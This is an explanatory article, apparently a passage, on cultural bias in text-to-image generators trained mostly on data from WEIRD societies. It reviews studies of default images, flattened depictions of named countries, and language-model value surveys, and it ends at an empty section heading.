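# Cultural bias in AI image generators trained on WEIRD data

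## What does WEIRD mean, and how is an image generator made and used?

An image generator is a computer program that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Examples include Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL·E and Google's Gemini. Researchers also call these systems text-to-image models. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people make around 34 million images a day with them. Developers build the systems from very large collections of captioned pictures, most of which come from the web. Many researchers argue that these pictures come mainly from societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), and that the generators reproduce the outlook of those societies.

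### Where the label comes from

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, asked whether findings from the usual participants in psychology experiments hold for people in general. They cited an analysis by the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett of the top journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. In those journals, 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries (North America, Europe, Australia and Israel), which held 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted only of psychology undergraduates.

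Published figures vary. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, report that 80% of participants come from the same 12% of humanity. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* gives a range of 70% to 90% from American studies, and the 2010 paper gives 96%.

"The Weirdest People in the World?" then compares populations in four steps, starting with industrialized societies versus small-scale ones, such as groups of foragers or subsistence farmers. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one line look longer. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while the illusion had no measurable effect on San foragers of the Kalahari. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers a stranger part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. Players in industrialized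 societies typically offered 40% to 50% and often refused offers below about 30%. In some of the smallest societies, people made low offers and the other players accepted them.

Henrich and colleagues reported that Western and non-Western industrialized societies also differed. Westerners described themselves more by personality and less by role or relationship. Americans looked longer at the main object in a picture, while East Asians looked more at the background. Henrich and colleagues had less evidence that Americans differed from other Westerners. They found no systematic research program on the question and relied on individual results, such as a finding that among people from six Western countries, only Americans preferred a choice of 50 ice cream flavors to a choice of ten. Students also differed from other Americans. When players could simply give part of a sum to a stranger, adults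 in Missouri gave 47% and first-year students gave 32%.

Many results were similar across groups. People in very different populations recognized the same basic facial expressions, and in all 37 populations of one survey, men placed more importance on a partner's looks than women did. The paper takes no position on whether culture, environment or genes caused the differences it reports.

Some of the best-known findings have since been challenged. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture almost certainly does not produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. Animals of several species are subject to it, it occurs in touch as well as sight, and an early expedition found two groups in India who saw it more strongly than English participants did. On the economic games, Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that players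 in different places may have understood the situation differently. These objections concern whether WEIRD people are psychologically unusual, not whether they are overrepresented in studies, and Baumard and Sperber agree that the imbalance in recruitment does harm. The same distinction matters for image generators, because pictures could come from a narrow part of the world without carrying a distinctive psychology.

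### What critics object to in the label

WEIRD combines five traits that do not always occur together. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) measures each trait separately, using average years of schooling, an index of industrial performance, income per person, a score for political rights, and the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of Western civilizations. Japan, South Korea, Chile and Argentina meet the paper's criteria for WEIRD but fall outside Huntington's West. Definitions of "Western" also vary. The 96% figure counts all of Europe and Israel, whereas Henrich and colleagues defined the West for their comparisons as northwestern Europe plus the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. "English-speaking" is a separate category. For example, van Liemt and colleagues ran their survey in English in India and Nigeria.

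*Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when researchers use the five letters of WEIRD as a measuring scale. The team includes all three researchers who wrote the original WEIRD paper. They looked at Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology studies with 15,305 participants in 36 countries. The project's researchers had scored each country on each letter, added the scores and split the countries at the average. This put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden, and Uruguay in the other. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues object that the label was a "consciousness-raising device" and never a theory of why populations differ. Their reanalysis with better measures of culture did not substantially change the project's result. They attribute this partly to samples with little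 cultural variety, since 39% of the participants were in the United States.

A second complaint is that the label divides the world into just two groups. Ghai, in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, argues that "non-WEIRD" lumps together most of humanity and fails to reflect the complexity of people's lives. *Beyond Behavior*, a study of how parents think about children's helping, warns of a return to simplistic two-way comparisons when migration and mixed cultures shape more and more lives. A commentary from the Association for Psychological Science adds that such comparisons neglect differences among people within each country.

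### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

That last objection applies to most research on image generators, because it sorts cultures by country. Kiden and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI, published between 2023 and early 2025. Many did not explicitly define culture and instead used measurable stand-ins, which the reviewers sorted into demographic ones such as nationality, material ones such as food and clothing, and non-material ones such as festivals. Demographic stand-ins were the most common, and only a few studies combined all three types.

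There are decent reasons for the habit. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, note that schools, media and political institutions tend to stop at national borders, and that governments collect most economic and social statistics by country. *CulturalFrames* (2025), a test set for image generators that covers ten countries from India to Poland, is based on the assumption that people in one country share a good deal of knowledge and many everyday norms. Countries are also convenient to work with, because a researcher can type a country's name into a prompt and recruit judges who live there.

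Taras and colleagues argue that a country can stand in for a culture only if people within it resemble one another and differ from people elsewhere. They pooled 558 studies that used the framework of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who scored cultures on values such as individualism, and found that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. That figure does not necessarily apply to generated images, because it describes answers to questionnaires. Generated images mostly show clothes, food and buildings, which might follow national borders more or less closely than values do.

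Nigeria is a clear example of this loss. British administrators created it in 1914 by merging two colonies. In van Liemt and colleagues' survey of 13 countries, 70% of Nigerian respondents put ethnicity or tribe among the three identities most important to their culture, while only 27% chose nationality. When researchers ask whether a picture looks "Nigerian", they are therefore asking about an identity that many Nigerians would not name first.

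Researchers in the field know the limits of country labels. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of bias in image generators, lists regional variation, minorities and diasporas among the things these labels obscure, and *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) treats countries as "evaluation contexts" rather than cultural identities. But Taras and colleagues had already complained that scholars add a paragraph on the limits of national averages and then use them anyway. Acknowledging the limits does not make the measurement more accurate, and a result about "India" in this literature is best read as a result about India as the study's prompts described it and its judges understood it.

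### One prompt, from web picture to finished image

If a user types only "a wedding", the prompt names no place, so the image is the generator's default output. The prompt also leaves open the clothes, the building, the guests and the food, and a cultural preference could influence these details at at least seven points.

The first is the supply of pictures. Developers gather images and their accompanying text from the web, often hundreds of millions of pairs or more. Dataset composition means which pairs they use and in what proportions. A culture can be underrepresented because its members post fewer pictures, or because their captions are in a language the developers did not collect. Captions can also bias the result even when there are enough pictures. If photographers label a church ceremony "wedding" and a Hindu one "Indian wedding", the word "wedding" alone will become associated with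 church ceremonies.

Developers then filter the pairs. They use software to remove small, damaged or pornographic images, and a model to remove pairs whose caption and picture don't seem to match. Some developers also use an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores how attractive a picture is, and keep only the pictures that score high. A matching model trained mostly on English will misjudge captions in Tamil, and an aesthetic predictor reproduces the taste of the people whose ratings it was trained on.

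The text encoder turns the words of a prompt into lists of numbers. Training places words and images of similar meaning near one another in a latent space, and van Liemt and colleagues point out that this nearness comes from the training data. If "wedding" lies closer to "white gown" than to "red sari", the picture is already biased toward the white gown before the generator starts drawing.

In a diffusion model, the most common design in recent years, developers add random noise to training pictures and train a network to predict that noise with the help of the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. Most systems strengthen the prompt's influence. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The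 result fits the prompt better, but pictures for the same prompt vary less, so a kind of wedding that was common but not universal in the training set can displace the others.

After this basic training, many developers tune the generator on human preferences. People compare two pictures made from the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model is trained to predict their choices. Developers use its scores to adjust the generator or to rank its outputs, so the results depend on who picked the pictures. Van Liemt and colleagues also criticize the method itself because it reduces culture to a choice between two options, with little support from social science.

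Some products put a language model between the user and the generator. In a step called prompt revision, the language model rewrites "a wedding" into a longer description, perhaps with a garden, a season and a dress, before the generator makes an image. Users may never see the new text. Language models have leanings of their own, and Zhou and colleagues found that, of five language models, GPT-3.5 gave survey answers closest to those of WEIRD countries. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) examines prompt revision separately.

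In the last step, the user, who chose the words and language of the prompt, often receives several pictures and keeps one. User-side effects are the influences that come from who uses a generator, what they ask for, what they keep and how they judge it. These effects can also affect later training, because a kept picture may go onto the web and into a later training set, and because some companies use customers' choices for preference tuning.

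To decide whether the finished weddings favor some cultures, a researcher needs to compare them with a reference distribution. Cultural skew is the measured departure from that distribution. Suppose 60 of 100 default weddings follow North American or European customs. The skew is large relative to world population, since the countries in Arnett's "Western" group together held only 12% of humanity, but there is none relative to a customer base that is 60% North American and European. A generator that matched world population perfectly could still flatten a culture, which means reducing it to a few recurring signs. For example, it could draw the right number of Indian weddings but give every one the same red sari, marigolds and elephant, and a count of countries would not detect this.

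## Why would an image generator carry WEIRD values?

The case for expecting WEIRD values in generated images has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the training pictures come from WEIRD societies.
2. Pictures carry norms as well as objects. A photograph of a family dinner shows food and furniture, but also who serves, who sits at the head of the table and whether anyone smiles at the camera.
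3. An image generator reproduces the regularities of its training data.
4. Its images therefore carry WEIRD norms.

### What each step needs as evidence

To support the first premise, researchers need to know where the training pictures come from, but few web pictures include that information. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labeled the people in an open collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. The software classed about 28% of the people as White, roughly four times the share of the next-largest group, and found no clear signs of race or ethnicity in more than half. But appearance is a poor guide to which society someone lives in, since a White person in a picture may live in Buenos Aires and a Black person in Chicago.

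There is some evidence for the second premise, that people in different societies picture the same subject differently. *Are societies becoming more self-centric?* cites a review by Morling and Lamoreaux, who found that public artifacts from Western countries were more individualistic (centered on the person rather than the group) than comparable ones from Asia. *Cultural Differences in Visual Contents in Picture Books* adds that American comic books tend to frame individual characters, while Japanese ones emphasize how the characters relate to the scene. Most of these comparisons are between the United States and Asia, so they reveal little about countries elsewhere, such as Nigeria or Peru. They also concern published work, while a training set includes many product photos and holiday snapshots, which may reflect cultural norms less strongly.

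Smiling for the camera is one such norm. FlowingData's *AI and the American Smile* (2023) summarizes an essay by Jenka Gurfinkel, who argued that generators reproduce the American smile because Americans say "cheese" for photographs. But Downes noted in *AI and the American Smile* that Gurfinkel's prompt asked for everyone to smile directly at the camera. The resulting images therefore can't show whether the generator adds smiles by default. Participants in *Imagining the Far East* (2025), an interview study about generated images of East Asian women, complained of exaggerated smiles, and one blamed a Western emphasis on confidence.

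The third premise has the strongest evidence, although it concerns gender rather than culture. Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they measured how often the matching training pictures showed women rather than men, then did the same for pictures from two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The gender balance in the training pictures predicted about 64% of the variation in gender balance in the generated ones. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-White people.

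Counting the training pictures from each culture is not enough to predict a generator's default, because captions also matter. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared training pictures with generated ones for 62 occupations. At first, Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training data by about 12.6 percentage points. The gap shrank to about 4.4 points when the comparison used only training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts and did not mention gender. People tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unusual for the job. Captions gave the person's gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, against 30% for male mechanics, so the word "mechanic" on its own goes mostly with men. In the same way, the word "wedding" on its own would go mostly with the kind of wedding that caption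 writers consider usual.

Even if all three premises are true, researchers still have to show that the norms are distinctively WEIRD and that they appear in the finished images. Pictures from everywhere show mothers holding babies, for example, so a generator that produces such images isn't necessarily showing WEIRD values. Preference tuning or prompt revision could also weaken or replace what the generator learned from its training pictures.

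### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Critics of image generators make at least four different claims, and they sometimes offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

One claim is that image generators produce Western images by default. In workshops run by Kiden and colleagues, the prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports a similar result for everyday objects such as kitchens and front doors. When the prompt named no place, Stable Diffusion's images were typically very similar to those it made when the prompt included "North America".

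Generators may also draw other cultures less accurately. That means getting a request wrong, which is a different problem from filling in unspecified details with Western defaults. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked two generators for people of 206 nationalities doing everyday activities. People wore traditional dress in 28.4% of the images, sometimes for athletics, where it was impractical.

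Critics also claim that the images show WEIRD values, meaning ideas about how people should live and treat one another. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), 62.8% of the images generated for "a successful person" showed a man in a suit at an office desk. Success could also mean supporting a large family.

If WEIRD viewers concentrate on the main object and ignore its surroundings, a generator might also learn their preferences in composition, drawing large central objects against sparse backgrounds. This effect is hard to separate from subject matter. *Cultural Differences in Visual Contents in Picture Books* cites a finding that American street scenes contain fewer objects than Japanese ones, so an uncluttered street in a generated image could reflect either American habits of attention or the smaller number of objects on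 American streets.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A generator could draw bacon and eggs by default and still draw excellent idli, a South Indian steamed rice cake, on request. It could also get a family's clothes and furniture right for their region, but seat everyone as equals in a home where the eldest would normally come first.

### The evidence from language models

Much of the evidence that AI systems have WEIRD values comes from language models. In the best-known study, *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues asked a GPT model the questions in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to matters such as family, religion, politics and trust. They compared the model's 1,000 answers to each question with answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and farthest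 from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

For each country, Atari and colleagues scored resemblance by correlating the model's answers with the average human answers. They then compared these scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 countries. Resemblance fell as distance grew, with a correlation of -.70, where -1 is a perfect straight-line decline and 0 is no linear relationship. This figure comes from the survey, although it is attributed to cognitive tasks in the paper's abstract.

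Resemblance also rose with income per person (.85), the United Nations' Human Development Index (.85) and internet use (.69). Atari and colleagues treat these results as confirmation of a WEIRD bias, though wealth and development predict the pattern at least as well as cultural closeness to the United States does.

The model also did two cognitive tasks. In one, it saw three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picked the two most closely related. People in WEIRD societies more often pair things by category (hair and beard), while others more often pair them by use (hair and shampoo). The model's choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, the model listed ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". As WEIRD people tend to do, it mostly gave personal traits rather than family ties or social roles.

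Atari and colleagues summed up their explanation as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". They called training data the most likely cause, but they did not examine the data or compare models trained on different data. On two of the main dimensions of variation in the survey, the model's answers were also unlike those of any human population, so they were not simply the answers of a typical WEIRD respondent.

Later studies found a similar lean in newer models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.4, on personal dilemmas set in ten countries. The models' advice was more individualistic overall than local people's survey answers, with the largest gap for Nigeria. Japan was the exception, with advice less individualistic than the survey answers, which the paper attributes to traditional stereotypes. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen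 and Ahmad (2026) tried to place twelve models on a map of countries' values. Two refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten landed in the half of the map associated with self-expression.

The exact positions are much less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad found that a friendlier or more combative prompt could move a model by up to 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words, which often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

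The correlation of -.70 does not carry over directly to pictures. It depends on a survey that asked people in dozens of countries the same questions, and a pictorial version would need people in as many countries to picture the same scenes. The training data also differ, since a language model learns from long texts and an image generator from pictures with short captions. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues point out that a language model can describe several kinds of success in one answer, while an image generator has to produce a single scene. This could make defaults stronger in pictures than in text.

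A language model's leanings can enter a picture directly when the model revises the prompt. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that images from six generators leaned toward individualism and equality, as the argument implies, but also toward long-term planning, a value most strongly associated with East Asia in Hofstede's surveys.

### Can skewed data produce balanced values?

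A model trained mostly on WEIRD material may still learn a good deal about how other people live. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the internal states of language models with World Values Survey answers from 43 countries. Countries with similar answers tended to have similar representations inside the models, even after accounting for geography. Users can draw on this knowledge to some extent through cultural prompting, such as naming a country. In a study described in *Measuring the Machine*, cultural prompting brought a model's answers closer to those of the local people for over 70% of countries.

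However, having information about many cultures does not determine which one a model depicts when a prompt names no country. In that study, even naming a country did not completely remove the bias. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that generators cannot draw other cultures than against the claim that their defaults are Western.

A more serious doubt is whether the training data cause the lean at all. Chinese developers made four of the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, and those four landed in the same half of the map as the American models. The Chinese developers may have used much of the same English-language web text, or the lean may come from later tuning or from the survey itself. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that a model's apparent culture depends at least as much on the survey as on the training data. However, BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages,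 was the least WEIRD of the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested, as we would expect if training data caused the lean. The five models differ in so many other ways that this result is only suggestive.

Photographs are a skewed sample of life in the society they come from, because people pose and companies photograph what they hope to sell. A generator trained on them could therefore pick up the conventions of advertising rather than the values of any society.

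### Western, American or English-speaking?

Many of the findings support a narrower label than "Western". The bacon and eggs, the kitchens and the front doors were all North American. Seshadri and colleagues studied versions of Stable Diffusion trained on the English-language part of a larger web collection. That part can include pictures from India and Nigeria with English captions, but it leaves out pictures with French or German captions, so "English-speaking" describes the source better than "Western".

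Language-model studies differ on which countries' values the models most resemble. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which five GPT models resembled both English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that answered as a "typical person" landed among Catholic European countries. Some study designs cannot settle the question. Atari and colleagues measured distance only from the United States. Lyu and colleagues found that images from prompts that named no country were generally closer to images set in the United States than to those set in China, but the only other countries they tested were India and Thailand. Without a European country, their comparison cannot distinguish an American lean from a German one.

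Defenders of the broader label can reasonably reply that these countries share many similar values, such as attitudes to democracy or immigration. That argument is much less convincing for breakfast, front doors or smiles, where an American default would look foreign in much of Europe too.

### Is a WEIRD value a flaw?

Even if the images do carry WEIRD values, it does not follow that they should carry other ones. Zhou and colleagues give an example from GPT-3.5, which answered that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders gave that answer, but only 23% of people in Tajikistan did. An answer halfway between the two would be more representative, but it would also be worse.

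Zhou and colleagues tested whether less WEIRD models do more harm by giving five language models questions from the World Values Survey. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely its answers matched those of the people there, then compared this ranking with a ranking on each WEIRD trait. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. These judgments matched human ones 91% of the time in a check of 150 answers against the Universal Declaration.

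| Model | Match with "Western" | Match with "Democratic" | Violations: Universal Declaration | Violations: Southeast Asian charter | Violations: Arab charter | Violations: African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .28 | .42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | .25 | .40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | .23 | .38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | .14 | .30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
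| BLOOM | .11 | .30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights. Under the Universal Declaration, that gap appears only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which they call the most WEIRD model, did about as badly as Qwen, and Llama-3 did worse than Qwen. Under all three regional charters, BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. The judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, which were also being tested, and the differences between models are small next to the judges' 9% error rate. Some of the violations are also doubtful, such as the answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" kept from running in elections, which describes a country's politics without approving of them.

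The results therefore show that GPT-4 did best, not that WEIRD models in general respect human rights more. In the table, every model's answers also tracked democracy more closely than Westernness, which is another reason not to treat WEIRD as one trait.

The moral point does not depend on these numbers, but it applies to only some of the critics' complaints. Human rights charters support equality between husband and wife, but not a preference for bacon and eggs. Getting a culture's clothes wrong is a mistake whatever one thinks of its values. Lyu and colleagues are also concerned that users may absorb values from images without noticing that there was a choice. This would matter even if the values were good.

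Other WEIRD answers reflect local conditions and are no better or worse than answers from elsewhere. GPT-3.5's answer on confidence in institutions such as the police was "quite a lot", which was also the answer of 60% of Germans but only 31% of Libyans. The two groups may have had different experiences of the police. A generated street scene with a friendly officer could be accurate for Germany but misleading for Libya.

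## What do image generators draw when a prompt names a culture, and when it names none?

A prompt such as "a kitchen" shows what an image generator draws by default, while "a kitchen in Ghana" shows what it can draw when asked for a specific country. Researchers have measured both, but to judge the defaults, they first have to decide what an unskewed set of pictures would look like.

### Skewed compared with what?

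Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures from the prompt "a kitchen", of which 40 look American and 10 look Indian. As with the weddings described earlier, whether this result is biased depends on the reference distribution. In this table, the population shares are real and the other percentages are made up.

| Reference distribution | United States | India | Verdict on 40 American and 10 Indian kitchens |
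|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 4% | 18% | Far too many American, too few Indian |
| The generator's users | 20% | 10% | Too many American, the right number of Indian |
| Kitchen photographs online | 50% | 5% | Too few American, too many Indian |

All three verdicts are right, because they concern different questions. World population is the right comparison if everyone has an equal claim to see a kitchen like their own. A company might prefer to match its users, but if its generator draws Indian kitchens badly, it may attract fewer Indian users, so their low share could be a result of the skew. Photographs online are the right comparison for testing whether a generator exaggerates the imbalance in its source material, although developers train on a filtered part of the web. The right comparison also depends on the subject. If the cars a generator draws by default matched world population,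 they would underrepresent the countries where most cars are.

A 2024 evaluation compared cultural groups' shares of default pictures, those whose prompts named no culture, with their shares of world population. It covered 193,700 pictures from DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, including default pictures of subjects such as food, clothing and festivals. The researchers trained software on the generators' pictures of 30 named countries, then used it to sort the default pictures into ten cultural groups. The South-East Asian group's share was 16.5% of what its population would predict, and the African group's was 47%.

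The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers used two kinds of software that often gave different results. One put 13.6% of DALL·E 2's default pictures in the Nordic group, and the other put 25.3%. The prompts also asked for a "special" item "from a country", which invites distinctive items rather than ordinary ones. Even so, the results give little evidence that all generators share a default. The group containing the United States, Canada and Britain accounted for about 24% of DALL·E 2's pictures but only about 3% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's.

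### Prompts that name no place

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate how well generated pictures reflected their own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). They used DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion to make pictures of ten common things, such as a house, a road, a wedding and a kitchen. Half of the prompts named the participant's country and half named no country.

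When the prompt named no country, the average score was 2.39. Only the United States and India scored above 3. The table gives the results for ten of the countries.

| Country | No country in the prompt | Own country in the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.2 |
| India | 3.23 | 3.74 | 0.5 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.5 |
| Brazil | 2.69 | 3.70 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.2 |
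| Germany | 2.26 | 3.64 | 1.4 |
| Australia | 2.26 | 3.35 | 1.1 |
| New Zealand | 2.23 | 3.10 | 0.9 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.6 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.5 |

"American" describes the pattern in these scores much better than "Western" or "English-speaking" does. South Africa and Brazil scored above Britain, while Australia and New Zealand scored below the average. India came second overall and first for DALL·E 2 alone. Basu and colleagues found no relationship between a country's score and its income per person (a correlation of -.03), and no significant difference between rich Western countries and the rest. Scores rose with population (a correlation of .64), perhaps because populous countries supply more training pictures.

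However, the sample was not well suited to comparing rich and poor countries. Fifteen of the 27 countries were European, South Africa was the only African one, and China, Indonesia and Nigeria were missing. People in different countries may also use a rating scale differently, so a change within one country is more reliable evidence than a gap between two. Naming the country in the prompt raised scores by an average of 1.44 points for DALL·E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. Naming the United States made little difference, as we would expect if the default pictures already looked American.

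The earlier comparison used generators from 2022. *Exposing Blindspots* repeated it with five newer open generators, including Qwen-Image from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers requested pictures of 36 kinds of subject, such as a chef, a snack and a landmark, first in China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States, then with no country named. They used software to group the pictures by visual similarity and compared how each prompt's pictures were spread across the groups.

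The most similar pair was American pictures and pictures from prompts that named no country, with a score of .892 (higher means more similar). China and South Korea came next at .888, followed by Kenya and Nigeria at .864. The default pictures therefore resembled the American ones about as much as the Chinese pictures resembled the South Korean ones. The result hardly varied between generators, so a generator from a Chinese developer does not necessarily produce Chinese pictures by default. In all five generators, the American and default pictures also looked modern rather than traditional.

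This method compares a generator's pictures only with each other, so it can show that adding "United States" to a prompt changes little, but not that either set looks like the real United States. The United States was also the only Western country included, as in Lyu and colleagues' comparison. The 2023 ratings, which included low scores from Germany and New Zealand, are therefore still better evidence that the default is American rather than broadly Western.

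India's high position in 2023 was probably not due to chance. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) cites a finding that default pictures overrepresent India, the United States, Britain and Canada. In *Exposing Blindspots*, Indian pictures were often closest to the American or default ones. This could mean the defaults contain some Indian features, or that the generators draw India in a partly American way.

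*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested two newer commercial generators, GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, with prompts such as "a person" and "someone". For "a person", 94% of the people GPT Image 1.5 drew had one of the two lightest skin types on a six-type scale, and none had either of the two darkest. GPT Image 1.5 mostly drew men, while the Google generator mostly drew women. Skin color is weak evidence of place, as it is for the people in the training pictures.

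Most participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops objected to Western defaults, though some accepted that a vague prompt needs some default. They suggested showing several pictures from different cultural settings. This would make the default easier to notice, but developers would still have to decide which cultures to include.

### Prompts that name a country

Naming a country can replace a foreign default with a narrow local one. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used four open generators to make 160,000 pictures of ten everyday things in 16 countries, with prompts such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria". A vision-language model (software that answers questions about pictures) described features such as the type of road. It also rated, from 1 to 5, how wealthy each scene looked and how well maintained the object was. Checked against human answers, its descriptions of features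 were correct 86% of the time.

Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with an average wealth rating of 2.31. Pictures of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain looked richest, at 3.53. In pictures of cars, dirt or gravel roads appeared behind 77% of the Nigerian cars, and paved roads behind 85% of the American ones. Whether 77% is too high depends on what it is compared with, because unpaved roads could make up a large share of Nigeria's road network but a much smaller share of the roads where Nigerians drive and photograph cars.

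The researchers also measured variety within each country. For a question with K possible answers, they calculated the entropy H of the answers, which is higher when the answers are more evenly spread. The diversity score is (e^H − 1) / (K − 1). With four possible types of road, the score is 0 if every picture shows dirt, 1/3 if half show dirt and half show asphalt, and 1 if all four types are equally common.

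For wealth, a perfect score of 1 would require as many luxurious houses as impoverished ones, which is unlikely to be true of any country. Real photographs are therefore a better standard than a perfect score. *GeoDiv* scored GeoDE, a collection of photographs that people took in many countries. For the appearance of objects, the photographs scored .60 and the generated pictures .44. For backgrounds, the scores were .42 and .31. These gaps are good evidence of flattening.

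Flattening also affects WEIRD countries. In *GeoDiv*, Britain, the United States, Japan and India were among the countries with the least variety, while Egypt, Colombia, Turkey and Spain had the most. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew 88% of British houses in brick and 99% of Egyptian houses in stone. The 2024 evaluation, however, found that pictures of the United States were the most varied in each of its three generators. That evaluation measured overall visual difference and included subjects such as performances and festivals, whereas *GeoDiv* counted specific features of everyday things. Whether generators draw WEIRD countries with more variety therefore depends on what researchers measure.

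### Four ways to get a named culture wrong

Low variety is a property of a set of pictures, but critics also complain about individual ones. Their complaints fall into four types: omission, wrong detail, stereotype and patchwork.

Omission means leaving out something that people from the culture would expect to see. *CulturalFrames* gives the example of a Hindu wedding without a sacred fire or a priest. The prompt mentions neither, so someone who checks the picture only against the prompt will find nothing missing.

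A wrong detail is something the generator includes but draws incorrectly. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators on 300 cultural objects from 64 countries, including banku, a kind of dumpling from Ghana. Given only the name, a generator drew a bank. When the researchers added "Ghana", it drew a man. When they added "dumpling", it drew dumplings, but a Ghanaian viewer found them generic. DALL·E 3 drew diyas, or Indian oil lamps, well, but its pictures of a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, did not even resemble pottery.

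Some of these mistakes come from words with more than one meaning, and they affect Western cultures too. In the 2024 evaluation, generators drew a Western suit for "Tang suit", a Chinese garment, and drops of water for "drop", a Dutch sweet.

Stereotypes are hard to identify from one picture. Many Nigerian cars are on dirt roads, so a picture of one is not a mistake, but a set in which nearly every car is on a dirt road gives a false impression. *Exposing Blindspots* found that image generators similarly tend to put wildlife into pictures of Kenya. Automatic prompt rewriting can also add stereotypes. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* lists "flamenco" and "paella" among the words tied to Spain.

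In a patchwork, the generator combines signs of a country that do not belong together, such as a national flag printed on ordinary clothes. Reviewers in the 2024 evaluation found patchworks in up to 21.9% of the clothing pictures and 26.5% of the performance pictures. Patchworks were most common for Canada in both versions of Stable Diffusion and for the United States in DALL·E 2. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced them in 47 of its 50 pictures of Canadian clothing. Canada has no national costume as widely known as the kimono, so the generator may have used flags because it had few other ways to make clothes look Canadian. If so, a patchwork indicates that the generator has no clear visual pattern for the subject, whether or not the culture is Western.

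### How often do these failures happen?

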